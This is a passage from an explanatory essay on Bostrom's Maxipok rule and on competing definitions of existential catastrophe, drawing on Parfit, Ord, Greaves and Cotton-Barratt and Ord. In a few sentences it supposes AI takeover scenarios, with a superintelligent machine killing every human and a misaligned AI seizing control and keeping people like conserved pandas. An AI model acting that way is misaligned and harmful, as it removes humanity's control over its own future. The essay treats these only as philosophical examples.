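# Avoiding existential catastrophe as the central aim of policy

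## The Maxipok rule and the ideas it rests on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced Maxipok in 2002 as a rule of thumb for people who want to act in the interest of humanity as a whole. The name is short for "maximise the probability of an okay outcome". An outcome is okay if it avoids existential catastrophe, meaning an event that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. Supporters use the rule to argue that preventing existential catastrophe should come before other good causes. Critics reply that it leaves out too much, above all the differences between futures in which humanity survives.

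### The wording, from 2002 to 2013

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed the rule after surveying possible existential disasters, from engineered viruses to badly programmed superintelligence. "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", he wrote, where an okay outcome is "any outcome that avoids existential disaster". He based the rule on his beliefs that the combined probability of these disasters was substantial and that the loss from any one of them would be enormous. He concluded that reducing the risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone who acts out of concern for humankind.

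A year later, Bostrom made a stronger statement. He told utilitarians who simply add up everyone's wellbeing that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", as *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of the rule, recounts. The version that most later writers cite dates from 2013, when Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* changed "disaster" to "catastrophe" and offered the rule as a guide to "impersonal" moral action. Impersonal concern gives equal weight to everyone's good and sets aside special ties. A parent who spends an evening with a sick child is not acting out of impersonal concern, so Maxipok gives her no reason to feel she has chosen badly.

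He also revised his definition of existential risk. In 2002 he defined it as a risk that threatened to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013 he had specified that the extinction must be premature and the potential must be for desirable development. Under this wording, a civilisation that achieves most of what it could and then dies with the last stars has not suffered an existential catastrophe. Deciding what counts as "premature" or "desirable" requires value judgements, and much of the later argument depends on them.

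Some of those judgements date from the field's origins. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe existential risk studies as a product of the last two decades and trace its first wave to a transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview, which hopes to carry people beyond their present biological limits. Bostrom's 2002 paper fits this description because the potential he had in mind included the chance to become "posthuman", with far longer lives and greater intellectual powers. People can want to avoid extinction without sharing that hope, but it is harder to say which catastrophes count as existential when people survive them without some picture of what the survivors would be missing.

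### Where existential risk sits among other risks

Bostrom sorts risks by three variables. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Severity, which he called "intensity" in 2002, is how badly the harm would affect each member of the group. Probability is how likely the harm is, given the best evidence now available. Bostrom's six-cell grid in *Existential Risks* uses the first two.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
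|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

A terminal harm either destroys its victims or cripples them permanently. An endurable harm may be dreadful, but the group can recover or find a way to live with the damage. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, as an endurable global risk, since humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan is also not an existential risk in his scheme, though it could be terminal for the cities it hit. He states that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Risks that threaten very large worldwide harm but leave recovery possible are global catastrophic risks, and a person who follows Maxipok cares about them mainly because they might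 lead to permanent harm.

The 2013 version of the grid adds a column for harms too slight to notice, such as the loss of one hair, and renames the "terminal" column "crushing". More importantly, it extends scope across time, adding levels above "global" for harms to many generations and harms to all or almost all future generations. Existential risk is in the corner that combines crushing severity with the widest scope. A global tyranny that soon collapses is also on the grid, but outside that corner.

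Probability would be a third axis, by which Bostrom means a reasonable estimate given what people know at the time. This can differ from what later turns out to be physically possible. Before the first atomic explosion, some of those involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people who had to decide could not yet rule that out. He later gives the analogy of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If you cannot tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you even if it is empty.

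### Parfit's three outcomes

The grid puts existential risk in the worst corner but does not show how much worse that corner is than the cells beside it. Bostrom addresses this with a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before, but it is harder to say which of the two differences is greater.

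Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater". In a world of eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit reasoned that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If the whole possible history of civilisation were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. Survivors of the first war might resume that history, but the second would leave nobody to do so.

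Parfit guessed correctly what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put the question to members of the public, but with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent of the British sample and 19 per cent of the American sample thought the step to extinction was the greater one. The changed figure makes this result more striking, because most people thought the final step was smaller even when it killed 20 per cent of humanity rather than 1 per cent.

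The answers changed considerably with prompting. When the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, the shares rose to 50 per cent in Britain and 39 per cent in the United States. When they told people that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a very long future better than today in every conceivable way, the shares reached 77 and 67 per cent. So the public's first answer seems to reflect what people attend to as much as a settled view that the future does not matter. But the last result comes from a scenario in which recovery and utopia were both certain, and neither would be certain after a real catastrophe.

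### Expected value, and whose lives count

Parfit compares outcomes that have already happened, but a person choosing what to do faces probabilities. The usual way to combine these with the size of a gain or loss is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, give the example of a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Its expected value is 100 lives, so it beats saving one life for certain, even though it saves nobody nine times in ten.

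Maxipok can be derived from expected value. If we assume for simplicity that a catastrophe is worth nothing, the expected value of an act is *p* × *V*, where *p* is the probability of an okay outcome and *V* is the average value of okay outcomes. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds a hundredth of *V*, which is a great deal if *V* is the value of a billion years of civilisation. If *V* is the same whatever one does, the act with the highest *p* also has the highest expected value. Bostrom has this sort of case in view when he writes that "given certain assumptions" the problem of deciding well reduces to following Maxipok.

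The size of *V* depends partly on whose lives count. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. A village of 200 people is twice as good as a village of 100 whose inhabitants are equally well off, even if the second hundred exist only because somebody decided to build more houses. Bostrom's 2013 argument starts from assumptions close to the total view, namely that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He calls this a simplified version of one important class of theories and does not try to show that it is true.

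A person-affecting view holds that outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, usually those who will exist whatever we choose. Suppose a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy. Other things being equal, the child's absence is a loss on the total view but not on the person-affecting view, because nobody is worse off.

The two views disagree about the last step in Parfit's wars. On the total view, it is by far the largest because the loss of future generations outweighs everything else. If only people who exist anyway count, the last step is 80 million deaths, which is horrific but a small fraction of the 7.92 billion before it. Survey evidence does not clearly favor either view. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, near the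 midpoint. A person-affecting view can still give strong reasons to prevent extinction, since extinction would kill everyone now alive, but it does not support the astronomical stakes on which Bostrom bases his argument.

### Why Bostrom rejects maximin

Bostrom thinks the maximin rule leads to absurdity when applied to existential risk. Maximin tells us to choose the act whose worst possible result is the least bad, and this caution may make it seem a better fit than Maxipok to someone who fears catastrophe.

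Bostrom's argument starts from the fact that no act can reduce existential risk to zero. For all anyone knows, a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could destroy the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case of every action. Suppose we can either throw a party or fund a vaccine programme that cuts the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 5. In the worst case both end in extinction, but the people at the party enjoy themselves first, so maximin recommends the party. It would do so even if the programme cut the risk to one in a billion, because maximin ignores how likely the worst case is. Maxipok recommends the vaccine programme because it takes that probability into account.

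A defender of maximin could refuse to consider cases as remote as a collapsing vacuum. This would avoid the conclusion that everyone should party as if there were no tomorrow, but it would concede Bostrom's point that probabilities matter. Bostrom notes that his objection does not necessarily apply to "maximin" as the term is used in welfare economics, where, following the philosopher John Rawls, it means judging societies by the prospects of their worst-off classes.

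### "A kind of satisficing rule"

To satisfice is to accept anything good enough instead of holding out for the best. In 2002 Bostrom called Maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", and "a kind of" is apt because the rule also involves maximising. Any outcome above a single threshold counts as okay, whether the future is magnificent or mediocre. But we must make the probability of an okay outcome as high as possible, so a 90 per cent chance is not good enough if 91 per cent is available.

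In a hypothetical case, one policy gives a 90 per cent chance of an okay future, with an average value of 50, and another gives an 89 per cent chance, with an average value of 100. Maxipok favours the first policy, but the second has the higher expected value, at 89 against 45. The two standards agree only if policies differ little in how good they make okay futures. Supporters and critics of the rule mainly disagree about whether real policies are like that.

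### A rule of thumb, and three ways to use it

In both papers, Bostrom calls Maxipok at best a rule of thumb, because there are clearly moral aims other than preventing catastrophe. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk to effective altruists, Bostrom (2014) explained why he wanted such a rule. "Maximise expected value" is no help as a guide, he argued, because a person who adopts it is still almost as far from a decision as before. Maxipok gives a less accurate target, but one that is easier to identify. Similarly, a chess program cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by rough features such as material and the safety of the king. Economists also use rough measures when they judge a policy by its effects on output, unemployment and inequality.

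He also described cases where the rule fails. If some catastrophes, such as a "hell scenario", would be far worse than extinction, it might be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make them less likely. Some changes to the long-run future may also be lasting without being drastic, and the rule doesn't account for those.

An individual can use Maxipok as a personal heuristic for deciding what to think about first, but by itself it gives little guidance on what to do. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. If the main effect is to speed up artificial intelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe, she may have made the world slightly worse. He found it very difficult to tell even whether faster economic growth was desirable by this standard.

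The rule is easier to justify as a philanthropic priority, because a donor only has to compare one use of spare money with another. Bostrom argues most directly for this use of the rule in his papers. He holds that altruism is scarce and that too much of it goes to projects that mainly make the giver feel good. In 2002 he judged that a million dollars could greatly increase the amount of research on existential risk, while the same sum spent on world peace would be "a drop in the ocean". A donor can accept that comparison and still think that most of the world's money should go elsewhere.

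Making the rule an aim of government requires much more. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing towards it, so markets and single countries will tend to supply too little of it. This is a good economic reason to involve governments. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that there is also a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction as "strictly more important than any other global public good". Coleman and colleagues found that 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, but a second American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

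Governments can also compel people, as donors cannot, so their mistakes can do more harm. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defended pre-emptive force, in an extreme case, against a country that refused to regulate a technology able to destroy the biosphere. By 2013 he was warning that speculative talk of danger could serve as a pretext for aggression, costly and oppressive security bureaucracies, and restrictions on civil liberties. He also warned that bungled attempts at foresight could easily increase existential risk.

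## Which outcomes count as okay

Maxipok divides all possible futures into two groups, so anyone who wants to follow it has to know which futures belong in each. In 2013 Bostrom described four classes of existential catastrophe. Humanity dies out in one of them, and in the other three it survives, at least for a time, but still fails. Philosophers have since proposed more exact tests, which give different results in some important cases, such as a world dictatorship that people have a slim chance of overthrowing.

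### Bostrom's four classes

The classes depend on technological maturity, Bostrom's term for productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation can develop and deploy any possible technology quickly and easily if it decides to, but it need not use them all.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
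| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology for good |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | Hostile aliens destroy a thriving civilisation |

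"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. Humanity would not be extinct if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us. Bostrom thinks such a change might be very desirable, and that permanently preventing all such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, asks whether it is too anthropocentric to count human beings as intelligent life but not chimpanzees. Bostrom addresses this in a footnote, taking "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.

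This broad meaning affects how we classify an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if a superintelligent machine killed every human and carried on without us, human-originating civilisation would not have died out, because the machine is a product of it. In Bostrom's scheme, this would be a flawed realisation if the machine reached technological maturity and then created little of value.

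Permanent stagnation takes three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its technology and never regains it. In a plateau, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level. In a recurrent collapse, civilisation rises and falls repeatedly until humanity dies out. Bostrom thinks each form needs a special explanation. An unrecovered collapse might happen because survivors lack some resource critical for rebuilding. A recurrent collapse needs a cause strong enough to bring down civilisation every time, too weak to kill everyone, and persistent enough to recur despite every attempt to learn from the last collapse. The longer the period, the less likely humanity is to stay between bare survival and maturity.

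A flawed realisation is "dismal" if it achieves only a small part of the possible value, and "irremediable" if nobody can feasibly fix it. In some cases humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. The example of machines without consciousness is one such case, since their world might be very rich and capable but contain nobody to enjoy it. In other cases the future starts well but cannot last, perhaps because humanity reaches maturity already split into factions that can never reunite and that waste their resources competing.

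Bostrom includes subsequent ruination "for completeness", because people today cannot do anything about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition. The risk of it still affects the value of preventing the other three kinds of catastrophe. If a mature civilisation had a 10 per cent chance of losing nearly everything soon afterwards, getting it safely to maturity would be worth about a tenth less. Bostrom thinks the chance may be very low, because a mature civilisation could spread across many worlds, would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and could take advice from superintelligent minds.

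These classes replaced a list from 2002, whose category names Bostrom took partly from a line by T. S. Eliot. A "bang" is a fairly sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never becomes posthuman. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises but achieves only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. For example, a person's mind copied into a computer might make itself vastly more intelligent and run the world to suit itself. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses whatever we value.

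The 2013 list measures success by what a civilisation can do, so people no longer have to agree on what "posthuman" means. It also splits up the category that Bostrom called whimpers in 2002. His examples then were the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary competition and defeat by an alien civilisation. Under the new list, such competition can make a realisation short-lived, while an alien attack on a civilisation with good prospects counts as subsequent ruination.

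The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses a simpler division based on what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence and the means of regaining it. The paper argues that deaths alone cannot measure how severe an existential catastrophe is, because people could lose all control over their future while remaining alive and well.

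### Some surprising verdicts

Even a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, as in Parfit's example, counts as okay if the survivors eventually rebuild civilisation and go on to reach technological maturity without ruining it. Bostrom thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who calls such a war an existential catastrophe has to explain why they would not. He also allows a long time for recovery, calling a delay of even several million years "brief" when the whole future is at stake.

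Taken literally, this makes Maxipok recommend some terrible policies. A policy might cut the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent but raise the chance of a war that kills billions from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If humanity were certain to recover from the war, the policy would make an okay outcome more likely, so Maxipok would recommend it. Nobody could actually be certain of recovery, and the added risk of permanent collapse might easily outweigh the gain. But under Maxipok, the policy would then be wrong only because of that risk, and the billions of deaths would still not count in themselves.

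An outcome can fail to be okay even if humanity survives indefinitely. Suppose a population of ten billion lived in peace and good health, with technology slightly better than ours, until the brightening sun made the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Bostrom's scheme counts this as an existential catastrophe because it is a plateau. He reasons that mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, and he calls the loss of that opportunity "a prima facie enormous loss". Since the loss is only prima facie, someone could still argue that the ten billion have missed nothing they needed.

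Ord comes to the same conclusion. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, which discusses his definitions and Bostrom's, quotes him as saying that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, simply locking in the present would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but may never have most of the life that was possible.

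The analogy is persuasive for a child because we know roughly what an educated adult can do, and because a particular person loses out. Neither is clearly true of humanity. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of Ord's book, describes a related doubt raised by the philosopher James Lenman. We are living in humanity's childhood if it lasts another million years, but in its old age if it ends tomorrow. We can therefore call an extinction premature only if we have some idea of how long humanity ought to last.

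Extinction after a long and successful history is okay, as the word "premature" in the 2013 definition implies. Bostrom calls such endings "existential successes" if humanity has first achieved "a reasonably large part" of its potential. Reaching maturity is not enough, because a civilisation that aliens destroyed the day after it matured would have suffered subsequent ruination. Bostrom gives no figure for how large a part is reasonable, and Maheshwari asks how anyone would establish that humanity had fulfilled its potential, or that it had not already done so.

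An existential catastrophe may be good. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction as a catastrophe, even if it would be fairly benign according to some theories of value. He also noted that one catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. The change makes it easier to tell whether an extinction counts as a catastrophe, but a supporter of Maxipok then needs a separate argument for avoiding it.

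### Four ways to define a catastrophe

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares definitions based on extinction, value actually lost, expected value lost and lost potential. She looks for a general test of whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe, whereas Bostrom lists kinds of failure.

Greaves defines the relevant kind of extinction as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The more obvious definition, "the end of the human species", fails in several ways. Our species will end eventually whatever we do, so the extinction has to be premature. It would not be a disaster if worthy successors replaced us, or if people left an uninhabitable Earth and flourished elsewhere. But the existence of unrelated aliens in another galaxy would not make up for the loss of life that originated on Earth.

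Greaves's definition adds the word "sentient" to Bostrom's wording, so machines that feel nothing do not count as survivors. In Bostrom's scheme, they are intelligent life that has survived but failed to create value. Greaves allows that a takeover by such machines need not be a catastrophe if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

Even this improved definition leaves out too much. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage was done when the regime took power, because after that humanity was bound to die out eventually, but if only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. They still recommend the term "extinction risk" whenever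 it is accurate, because everyone understands it.

We could instead define an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. This covers the takeover, but nobody can be sure at the time whether an event qualifies. Greaves gives an example in which helping someone cross the road counts as an existential catastrophe. The delay slightly changes who meets whom, so different people are born, and a century later one of them sets up a permanent tyranny.

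Counting only the harm contained in the event itself isn't a good way to avoid this result, because it would exclude the clearest examples of existential catastrophe, including extinction. The harm of an existential catastrophe mostly consists of what follows, or fails to follow, over the whole of the future, whereas we call the Boxing Day tsunami a catastrophe partly because we count the deaths it caused as part of the tsunami. Greaves thinks we could also accept the odd verdict about the road. Accepting it wouldn't lead us to spend money on stopping people from helping others cross, since as far as anyone can tell, refusing to help is just as likely to end in tyranny.

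### Greaves's test

Greaves prefers to define a catastrophe by the expected value it destroys. Her test compares an event with a standard example of a terrible loss: humanity going extinct immediately but painlessly. An event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of the future by more than a chosen fraction, *α*, of what painless extinction would destroy. If *C* is the event and *X* is painless extinction, the test is:

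*E*(now) − *E*(*C*) > *α* × [*E*(now) − *E*(*X*)]

*E*(now) is the expected value of the future given what we know, *E*(*C*) is what it would be if *C* happened, and *E*(*X*) is what it would be if humanity painlessly died out. The left side is the loss from *C*. The bracket on the right is the value of humanity's future, which Greaves defines as whatever extinction would take away. Because both sides measure differences, we do not have to decide which outcome has a value of zero.

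For example, suppose the future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. An event that left us with a future worth 30 would be a loss of 70. If *α* is 0.5, a loss of more than 50 is a catastrophe, so this future is not okay. If *α* is 0.9, only a loss of more than 90 is a catastrophe, so the same future is okay.

The choice of *α* matters a lot, and no fact about the world settles it. Greaves suggests 90 per cent and says 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She thinks some vagueness is desirable because the concept is vague. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord leaves the threshold vague. He requires that "the greater part of our potential" be lost, which sounds like just over 50 per cent, but also that hardly any of it be left, which sounds closer to 90 per cent. Convergence Analysis prefers "the vast majority" and puts smaller lasting losses in a separate category that may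 still be important.

For someone who follows Maxipok, moving the threshold can reverse a decision. Suppose a government can prevent either a 2 per cent chance of a future worth 30 or a 1 per cent chance of extinction. At *α* = 0.5 both are catastrophes, so the government should prevent the more likely one. At *α* = 0.9 only extinction is a catastrophe, so the government should prevent extinction. Expected value requires no threshold and favours preventing the first danger, which saves 1.4, over preventing extinction, which saves 1. The high threshold leads to the worse choice here because a loss of 70 then doesn't count.

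The test also covers futures that are worse than extinction. A future worth −50 would be a loss of 150, which exceeds any threshold. However, the test has a problem if extinction would not be bad. Some people think humanity does more harm than good because of what it does to other species, and some moral views give so much weight to suffering that they may not count extinction as a loss. If extinction would be an improvement, the bracket on the right becomes negative, and even an event that changed nothing would count as a catastrophe. Greaves says that people with these views would need to compare events with something other than extinction. They may well still want the concept, since they could regard a permanent world tyranny as a catastrophe even if extinction is not.

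Expected value depends on which probabilities we use. Greaves prefers those that the available evidence supports, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves also calculates *E*(*C*) from what an event would cause, not from what it would merely reveal. This distinction matters when a dictatorship is secretly permanent. Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, which excludes enormous but short-lived suffering.

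Using expected value changes whether some recoverable wars count as existential catastrophes. Suppose a war leaves humanity with a 40 per cent chance of full recovery, and almost nothing if recovery fails. The expected value of the future falls from 100 to about 40. At *α* = 0.5 the war is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if the survivors later recover completely. Bostrom's classes depend on the eventual outcome, so a war followed by complete recovery would not be an existential catastrophe under them.

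### The dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch

The disagreement is easiest to see in a case that Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it.

Suppose a lasting dictatorship is worth 0 and a successful escape would restore a future worth 100. If the takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 1, it is a catastrophe even at *α* = 0.9. The small chance of escape has some value, but it only reduces the loss from 100 to 99.

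Definitions based on potential can give a very different answer. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and he deliberately does not say exactly how possible futures determine that potential. One natural reading is that our potential is the best future still possible. An excellent future is still possible under the dictatorship, so on this reading the takeover has not reduced our potential and does not count as a catastrophe.

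Greaves's further reason for rejecting this reading is that, strictly speaking, almost nothing ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back where it was, so extinction might not reduce the value of the best possible future. We could exclude such remote possibilities, but then we would be using probabilities to decide which futures count, which leads back towards expected value.

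Another reading defines potential as the value we should expect if humanity acted as well as it could from now on. This fails because it ignores that we don't expect people to act well, which is what makes many catastrophes terrible. Under a permanent dictatorship, for example, it assumes that everyone, including the dictator, will follow the best possible course.

The table shows how the definitions classify the takeover, depending on what happens later.

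| What counts as a catastrophe | If the regime lasts | If people soon overthrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | Okay | Okay |
| Large loss of actual value | Catastrophe | Okay |
| Large loss of expected value | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Loss of the best possible future | Okay | Okay |

Maheshwari raises a different problem with the idea of potential. If it means every future still open to us, it includes futures full of war, genocide and mass suffering. Extinction would then be bad partly because it deprives us of those futures too, and it is odd to regret losing them. She suggests that we could count only the good futures, or say that extinction is bad because it prevents humanity from fulfilling its positive potential. Either change is easy to make, but requires a view about which futures are good.

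Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, means expected value. This makes the concept clearer but creates a difficulty for Maxipok that she does not discuss. Her test applies to events, while under Maxipok we aim for outcomes that avoid existential catastrophe. If the takeover was a catastrophe, a history in which people overthrow the regime and build a wonderful civilisation still contains a catastrophe. Read literally, Maxipok would not count that history as okay and would give people no reason to preserve the chance of overthrowing the regime.

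The sensible remedy is to judge outcomes by the value they actually lose and compare choices by their expected value. Then the dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of ending in an okay outcome, and anything that raises that chance to 2 per cent is worth doing. Greaves considers the definition by actual value reasonable. This definition also fits the idea of existential risk well, because we can estimate the chance of a large loss without knowing whether it will occur.

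### Who decides what is desirable

Bostrom says he defines extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms. An observer with enough information could tell whether humanity had died out or failed to reach maturity without deciding whether that was bad. But calling a realisation "dismally flawed" is a value judgement. Subsequent ruination also requires one, because it assumes that a civilisation had good prospects to lose. Bostrom compares existential risk in this respect to democracy. Nobody needs a moral theory to see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a particular country is one.

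Nearly everyone would agree about some outcomes, such as Bostrom's example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. Other outcomes divide people deeply. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's description of a "desired dystopia", a terrible future that people choose because they fail to see what is wrong with it. One of his examples is a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, whose believers might call that outcome the fulfilment of history.

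Whether an outcome counts as okay can also depend on whose good we consider. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a smooth transition to a posthuman civilisation eighty years later. Nearly everyone alive in 2002 would die before it happened. He wrote that if "desirable" means desirable for those people in particular, even this success would be a major existential risk.

Bostrom thinks we should treat uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts. If we are unsure whether an event would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we have some reason to prevent it. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, there would still be an existential risk that it was the wrong one. This is a good reason for caution before making a permanent choice, but it doesn't help a government identify which of its citizens' hopes for the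 future are dangerous mistakes.

A government that adopted Maxipok would need some way to decide which outcomes count as okay. Descriptive classes of catastrophe do not entirely avoid this judgment, because someone must first decide that failing to reach technological maturity is a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 examples of a "crunch" included a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that came to dominate the world and permanently stopped technological progress. Officials who accepted that classification could treat a peaceful campaign against new technology as a threat to humanity's entire future. People who wanted a modest and stable world could reasonably object that the government had written its own ideals into a safety target.

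One response is to use a narrower target. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have each suggested, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. For example, scientists who avoid explicit value judgements might find it easier to discuss. A legal definition limited to extinction and the collapse of civilisation would also be easier for people with different values to accept and for courts to apply.

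Greaves doubts that this would remove the disagreement. People who use a descriptive definition can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, while people who use an evaluative definition can agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She doesn't think either definition is clearly better for useful discussion. But for a public target, I think disagreement about how bad the events are is easier to manage, because voters can debate how much to spend on preventing a known list of events, but an agency cannot do its work if nobody agrees what is on the list.

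The narrower target leaves out some of the worst futures on Bostrom's list. A permanent world tyranny need not involve extinction or collapse. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes another future that would involve neither, in which a misaligned AI takes control, creates almost nothing of value, and conserves human beings much as we conserve giant pandas. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* tries to describe such futures with its third endpoint, permanent disempowerment, which is defined by who holds power. That is easier to observe than how much value is missing. But someone who would happily live under a wise and kind machine might deny that losing power was a catastrophe.

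### Existential eucatastrophe

An event can greatly increase the future's expected value, just as another can destroy most of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the first kind an existential eucatastrophe, and the chance of one "existential hope". They take "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden turn for the better near the end of a fairy tale. Their main historical example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future.

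The concept helps to describe people's escape from the dictatorship. The takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 1, and the escape raises it back to 100. If the chance of escape disappears instead, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a second existential catastrophe, because the further loss, though only 1, is all the expected value that was left.

Bostrom's definition doesn't need a separate concept of eucatastrophe. It compares the future with the best that humanity could achieve, so failing to bring about a eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find this way of talking unnatural. If life never appears on a planet where it might have, it seems clearer to say that something wonderful failed to happen than to call billions of years without life one long catastrophe.

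The two descriptions often support the same action. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity settles space and 20 if it never does, and settlement has a 30 per cent chance. The expected value is 44. Settlement would add 56, more than the original expected value, so it would be a eucatastrophe. Ruling out settlement would reduce the expected value by 24, or 55 per cent, so it would be a catastrophe at *α* = 0.5. A programme that makes settlement more likely therefore both increases existential hope and reduces existential risk.

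Greaves points out that the match no longer holds when success is already very likely. If settlement has a 95 per cent chance, the expected value is 96. Success would raise it by only 4, while failure would lower it by 76, so failure is a catastrophe but success is hardly a eucatastrophe. She also notes that we may not want to call "humanity never settles space" an event, because it doesn't happen at any particular moment.

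Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that some people already work to increase existential hope by preparing the world for future obstacles. Greaves finds the connection to existential hope obscure, because preparing for future dangers is a way of reducing existential risk. Her own candidates for future eucatastrophes include space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI. She leaves open how much anyone can raise the chance of such events, and at what cost.

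## When a loss is irreversible

People have made most dangerous technologies safer by using them, seeing them fail and fixing what went wrong. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the flight recorders, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of that type. Bostrom calls this the reactive approach and says it fails "when there is no opportunity to learn from failure". An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so humanity cannot learn from one and do better next time. It would have to foresee the danger and get its precautions right at the first attempt, which Bostrom thinks few institutions can do consistently.

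People can still learn from smaller accidents, near misses and experiments. Bostrom thinks a major disaster short of an existential one might some day push the world to act, though he calls this the worst possible way to concentrate minds. How much people can learn from such a disaster depends on how closely it resembles the larger one. If a laboratory leak infects ten people, investigators can find out how the germ escaped, but they learn much less about whether anyone could stop it once it had infected a billion.

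Trial and error also fails after existential catastrophes that leave many survivors, if those survivors cannot try again. Under a permanent dictatorship, for example, people may understand exactly what went wrong but have no way to fix it.

### Permanent losses and very large ones

A loss can be permanent without being large. Most of Sophocles's plays are lost for good, and nobody would call that an existential catastrophe. Greaves describes a large loss that is not permanent in a case she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in unrelieved torment. They outnumber everyone we would expect to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200.

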